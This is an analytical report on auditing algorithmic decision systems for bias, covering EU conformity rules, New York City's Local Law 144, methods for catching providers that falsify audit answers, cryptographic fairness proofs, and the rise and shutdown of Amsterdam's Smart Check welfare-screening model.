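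Even access to the model lets an auditor test only one part of the chain. An auditor who tested nothing else would miss a fixed rule like the one in the earlier example, which raised group B's rate of wrongful refusals to 25%. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore traces candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing one tool.

### Self-assessment and certificates in the EU

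For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment, demonstrating that the system meets the AI Act's technical requirements. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers need a notified body if they have not applied harmonised standards.

Assessed systems carry the CE marking, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as a marking by which "a provider indicates" that the system conforms. On the lender's credit model, the marking would be the lender's own statement, though people may take it for outside approval.

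A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification only if it did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment. A lender that describes its yearly retraining in that initial assessment may therefore be able to replace the model several times without a new assessment, which makes its release tests more important.

To certify a management system, an outside auditor examines the company's procedures and a sample of the records they produce. The auditor might confirm that the lender has a procedure for testing every new model and that staff followed it. A test could still find that a model refuses 25% of creditworthy applicants in group B, and the responsible manager could accept that result in writing. The lender would have followed its procedure and could keep its certificate, which is mainly evidence that records exist for an auditor to examine.

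### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

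The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

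The median can also be the wrong cutoff to test, because an employer may use a higher one. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

#### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

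These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the report somewhere on its website, sent notices by email, decided to keep a bad result private or concluded that the law does not apply to its tool. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

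Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

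Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, though they could not prove it was the cause.

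#### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less contradictory than it seems, because one audit contains many ratios. The larger problem was the data. Some auditors used invented test data, in one case with scores from a random number generator. Others pooled several employers' records, as the law allows, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

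In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose an employer's tool selected 45% of men and 80 of the 200 applicants known to be women (40%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool selected none, the women's rate would fall to 80 / 300 and the ratio to 0.59. If it selected all 100, the ratio would be 1.33. Using bounds like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share was 28%.

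Pooling results from different jobs can hide discrimination even when the data are complete. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse work, and another 100 of each apply for jobs in finance. The tool selects 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse, but 20 Black and 40 white applicants for finance. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate is 1 overall but 0.5 for finance.

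When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately in the pymetrics data, they found that 26% of applications from Black applicants were for positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black people. For Asian applicants, the figure was 15%. Combining positions into occupational groups hid almost all of this adverse impact. Under US employment law, adverse impact is assessed separately for each position (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*), so an employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit may be looking at the wrong number. The true extent of the adverse impact is uncertain, because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study.

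#### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

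Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that there had been few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because most callers cannot get through and applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

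The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for breaches that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that performs these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Better enforcement would not change the law's coverage test or the calculations the law requires.

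### Showing the auditor a fairer system

A company that knows which queries come from an auditor can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what came up. A company can also hand over a favourable sample of its records, or explain its decisions with a simpler model that looks fairer than the real one.

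Few false answers are necessary. Suppose an auditor tests the lender's approval gap of 14 percentage points on 5,000 applications, 1,000 of them from group B, and tolerates a gap of 10 points. Godinot and colleagues prove that the lender must change at least this many answers to pass:

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group = (0.14 − 0.10) × 1,000 = 40

By reporting 40 refusals in group B as approvals, the lender would pass with less than 1% of its answers falsified.

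The auditor can add "canaries", which are cases whose real outcome it already knows, perhaps because volunteers applied for loans last month. If the lender cannot recognise them, the auditor's chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − false answers / all answers)^(number of canaries)

With 50 randomly chosen canaries, the chance of detection is 33%. The auditor can do better by choosing canaries from the people whose decisions the lender gains most from misreporting. The lender actually refused 380 of the 1,000 people in group B and has to misreport 40 of those refusals, so 20 canaries chosen from the 380 would give an 89% chance of detection.

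Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the lender which cases the auditor will use. The lender records its decisions on a larger set, say all 10,000 applications, and gives the auditor a cryptographic digest that prevents later changes to the record. The auditor then reads 5,000 of the decisions using private information retrieval, a way to look up database entries without revealing which ones. For a database this small, each lookup takes about a millisecond.

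Because the lender does not know which half the auditor will read, it now has to falsify answers across the whole set, with a safety margin. By the researchers' formula, 235 false answers would give it at least an 80% chance of passing, and 50 random canaries would then have a 70% chance of exposing it. In the researchers' calculations for models for three real datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped little where one group was very small. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

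The real benefit may be smaller, because the formula gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, not the minimum. By an ordinary estimate of sampling error, the lender would need only about 100 for the same 80% chance. The canaries would then expose it about 40% of the time, not much more than the 33% without hiding.

An auditor can also use what it knows about the cases to detect dishonest answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses a company that gives the auditor answers that seem fair but differ as little as possible from its model's real ones. An auditor with data on similar cases can work out which answers a plausible model would give and treat answers far from these as dishonest. This works only while the auditor keeps its knowledge secret, because a company with the same knowledge could choose answers that look both fair and plausible. An honest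 company with an unusual model might also look suspicious.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

Even an honest answer to every audit query does not stop the lender from using a different model for its customers. Cryptographic certificates address this in three steps:

1. **Commit to a model.** The lender publishes a short code calculated from all the numbers in its model and a secret random value. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it.
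2. **Prove a property.** The lender produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing the model. The statement might be that the model wrongly refuses at most 12% of the creditworthy people in each group of a particular dataset.
3. **Tie each decision to the model.** When the lender scores an applicant, it also proves that the committed model produced this score from this applicant's data.

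For each query, *FairProof* (2024) issues a certificate of how fair the model is for inputs like the applicant's. The certificate comes with a proof that it is correct and that every customer gets the same model. The experiments covered only fully connected neural networks, a simple type.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system that certifies fairness between groups. The company trains and corrects its model privately, commits to the resulting model and proves properties of it, because proving every step of the training would take too much computation. OATH guarantees that the committed model is at least as fair as one that an honest company would get from a standard correction, that this fairness carries over to client data, and that the company uses the committed model for the "vast majority" of client queries.

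Checking a random sample of decisions can show that a lender probably used the same model for the vast majority of them, but not that it did so for all. Suppose a checker verifies 100 random decisions out of a lender's 10,000. If the lender used another model for 200 people, the checker would have an 87% chance of noticing. If it did so for only five people, the chance would be 5%. An applicant who wants certainty therefore needs a proof for their own decision.

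*FairZK* (2025) needs less computation because it calculates fairness from the model's parameters and some summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. It relies partly on a limit on how much each layer of a network can magnify differences between inputs. If the whole network can magnify them at most threefold, two inputs that are 0.01 apart cannot give outputs more than 0.03 apart. Such limits are quick to prove but may make a model look less fair than it is. FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That is fast enough for a lender that updates its model once a year, but the language model in Zhang and Chu's tests was about 500 times as large.

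A valid proof can still support a misleading claim. If the lender commits to a dataset that counts late payers as non-repayers, or leaves out everyone whom a fixed rule refused, the proof will be valid even though the data are wrong. The lender also chooses which property to prove, so it could prove equal approval rates and leave out wrongful refusals. The proof covers only the model's score, not what a reviewer does with it. An auditor therefore still needs access to the lender's application records to compare them with the committed data, although cryptography was supposed to make that access unnecessary.

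### Mandatory access and independent funding

New York's experience supports mandatory access. Employers there usually rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically have neither the vendor's training data nor access to the tool's inner workings. A law that binds only employers cannot fix this. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to submit audits to a public archive and keep old versions available, because they saw employers and auditors overwrite earlier audits. An archive would make missing audits easier to notice but would not ensure that published audits are accurate.

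Whoever pays the auditor can influence the result. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Better evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much independent payment alone would achieve.

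A financial regulator could copy this arrangement and charge lenders for it. If an audit cost €40,000 a year, the invented lender would pay €1 for each of its 40,000 annual applications. An employer with 400 applicants a year would pay €100 for each. Small employers therefore have good reason to share an audit, but sharing brings back the problem of pooled data. They could split the cost of examining the tool and still each report their own selection rates, combining several years of data if necessary.

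Privacy is a serious objection to giving auditors individual records. In the EU, Article 4a bans access by other parties, which also seems to prevent an outside auditor from seeing the lender's data on ethnic origin. The auditor could instead send its test to the lender's testing service and receive only totals. To check that the service returns correct totals, the auditor could first submit invented records with known answers.

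Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Confidentiality duties can bind an auditor who inspects the model, the hidden-sample method reveals no more decisions than an ordinary audit of the same size, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the model except the proven claim. Before releasing a model, the lender can also, with almost no effort, give the auditor a commitment to that version. If the auditor later inspects a model, it can check that the version matches the one registered.

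## Amsterdam's welfare screening model, from specification to shutdown

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. The city set out to make the model fair, tested it for bias before using it, and abandoned it in 2023 after a live pilot. Few public bodies have given outsiders as much access to a decision system as Amsterdam gave journalists to Smart Check.

### Goals and early objections

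When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check.

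According to internal city documents cited in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than its caseworkers achieved. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save up to 125 people from debt collection and the city €2.4 million a year.

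In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, including welfare recipients. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had three objections: the model used variables such as year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory; it processed a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities; and the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so the city would be screening about 97 honest applicants for every three fraudulent ones.

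The developers removed age and some other variables, then continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved it.

### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old investigations

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes a joint effect for two inputs, then adds them up. Staff can see how much each input, such as an applicant's assets, contributed to the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

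This design makes it possible to explain one person's score, but not to tell how often the model wrongly flags women or foreign nationals. That rate depends on who applies and has to be measured.

According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and someone in another department decided on the application. Staff also received training and instructions on the risk of relying too much on the model.

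The training data were the weakest part of the design. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they contained no outcomes for applications that nobody had found suspicious. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias.

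### The first model's errors

In this case "positive" means flagged, so the false positives are the people burdened without cause.

Amsterdam's analysts ran the first model in May 2022, the same month the city published its handbook on fairness. They used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

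Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model's results.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant an investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
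| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted the harm of groundless investigations to fall evenly across groups. It rejected an alternative measure, the share of each group's flags that were wrong, because it thought this reflected the efficiency of the predictions and did not capture the overall effect on vulnerable groups. By that measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags on their applications were wrong more often.

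The choice has a practical advantage, because an office can calculate the wrongly flagged share of a group by investigating only the people the model flags. To calculate the chance that the model flags an innocent person, the office also has to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

But equalising the city's measure can leave innocent people in one group at greater risk of being flagged. The percentages in the table imply that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applications did not warrant an investigation. If the city had reduced the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.70 / 40.3), compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The city would have met its definition of fairness with innocent non-Dutch applicants still about 1.3 times as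 likely to be flagged.

The table also shows that the model was not very accurate. By the same arithmetic, it classified about 60% of Dutch and 58% of non-Dutch applications correctly. Flagging every non-Dutch application would have been correct for 60% of them, slightly more than the model's 58%.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model's bias differed from theirs and, according to Lighthouse Reports, was worse for vulnerable groups overall.

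### The correction

The developers reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This almost removed the difference between the two groups in the share of applicants wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention.

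But the correction substantially widened the gap in the share of wrong flags, probably because it now took less evidence to flag Western applicants and more to flag others. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

The city corrected only for nationality, so men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already been wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) concludes from simulations that the harms of this technique do not appear in parity measures or overall accuracy, and recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after using it. In Amsterdam, that comparison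 would have had to include parents to reveal the wider gap.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in a letter that reweighting could not guarantee fairness for combinations of characteristics. The model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

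In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August, the Algorithm Register as April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam as April to August.

The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

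The rise in investigations has a plausible explanation. Lighthouse Reports points out that the threshold was probably too low, because the training data contained far more investigation-worthy cases than real life does. A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If half of the training cases are investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of live applications are investigation-worthy and nothing else differs, the odds for the same application fall to

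1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only live applications with a probability of at least 56%.

A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but there is no reason to expect it would have removed the new bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. The pilot's bias also matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers. Investigators decided which flags were wrong, so if they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, those groups would show more false positives however the city selected cases. But this can't be the whole explanation, because experts also judged the first model's flags, and those errors fell on men and foreign nationals.

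The pilot's design made it harder to compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old selection process, which ruled out a direct comparison. If so, the city could only compare the pilot with earlier periods, when different people had applied. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a fair comparison.

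openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the results. In its summary of the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, the number of false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with almost the same success rate mean more groundless ones. The journalists' account is better supported, since it rests on detailed outcome tables from the city, while the platform's page is a short summary of how residents took part in the project.

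### Could the reversal be due to chance?

"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Lighthouse Reports describes the pilot's biases but doesn't state how many men, women, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants there were, and without those numbers nobody can calculate the exact sampling error.

The total of 1,600 applications allows a rough check of the gap between women and men. Suppose there were 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the gap could be due to chance. With the same group sizes, the gap would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. A Bonferroni correction for the eight characteristics the journalists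 tested would raise that figure to about 29%.

This does not show that the model was fair, because a pilot of this size could easily miss a real gap between 10% and 12.2%. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

### Testing the model without seeing personal records

The journalists requested the city's documents, code and data in early 2023, and the city soon disclosed the code, the documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

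The totals were confusion matrices for eight characteristics: gender, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood, and being under 30, 40 or 50. They covered the training and test data, the first check on recent applications, and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists used them to test for biases the city had not considered, and found one against parents.

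The journalists had to trust the city, which could have returned false numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not published.

More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the split of its data into training and test cases, so nobody can be sure that a repeated test leaves out the cases the model learned from. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to broadly the same conclusions. The city could have avoided this by saving the list of test cases and the exact version of the data with each model.

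### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project could not meet the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination "with certainty". The council agreed on 17 April 2024.

Neither a statistical test nor the caseworkers could have met that condition. A usable requirement would have set the largest tolerable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to detect it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement. That might have supplied the missing data, but at the pilot's error rate it would also have put more innocent people under investigation. The city could have collected much of the same evidence without consequences for applicants,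 as it had done with the first model.

### What people concluded from it

There is a good case that the safeguards worked. The city looked for bias, found it and stopped after 1,600 applications, whereas officials in the childcare benefits scandal carried on for years. But people investigated during the pilot still suffered from its errors. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalls discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally.

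De Zwart concludes, more harshly, that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks nobody can legitimately judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. The pilot does not prove this. Its model was trained on 3,400 unrepresentative cases and had a badly chosen threshold, so its results are weak evidence of what a better model could do. But de Zwart's argument about combinations of characteristics is strong in practice. If 1,600 applications are too few to settle a comparison between men and women, they are also too few to show how the model treats migrant women in one postcode.

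Others disagree about how far to restrict such systems. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government. It has called on public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*).

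Equal error rates were never the Participation Council's main concern. Of its three objections, the developers could fix only the one about variables by changing the model. Even with equal error rates for every group, the model would have processed the data of many honest people to find a few irregularities, without democratic control. De Koning thought the group had "too much emotion" ever to have approved the plan. That does not answer the Participation Council's objection that the screening was disproportionate. The city could have debated that objection before it built anything. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and IJmker says they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

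Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about the shutdown because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model did not remove discrimination. But if the journalists' figures are correct, the model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, and the investigations did not find problems noticeably more often. That would make the harm from groundless investigations a good reason to stop, even if the two processes were equally biased.

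The city has been slower to deal with its caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on this but postponed it several times. In a draft letter to the city council, the city accepts that it cannot fully prevent bias because everyone has some (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). A second employee checks every decision on an application, and the city planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a suspicion. Comparing the two could show whether staff suspect some groups more often than the facts justify, but a reliable comparison would take many checks. If 3% of cases are fraudulent, 500 random checks would find about 15, too few to compare groups reliably, and would subject about 485 honest people to a check.

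De Zwart suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then usually mean an unnecessary letter or phone call, although the city would still need to justify using residents' personal data for the search.
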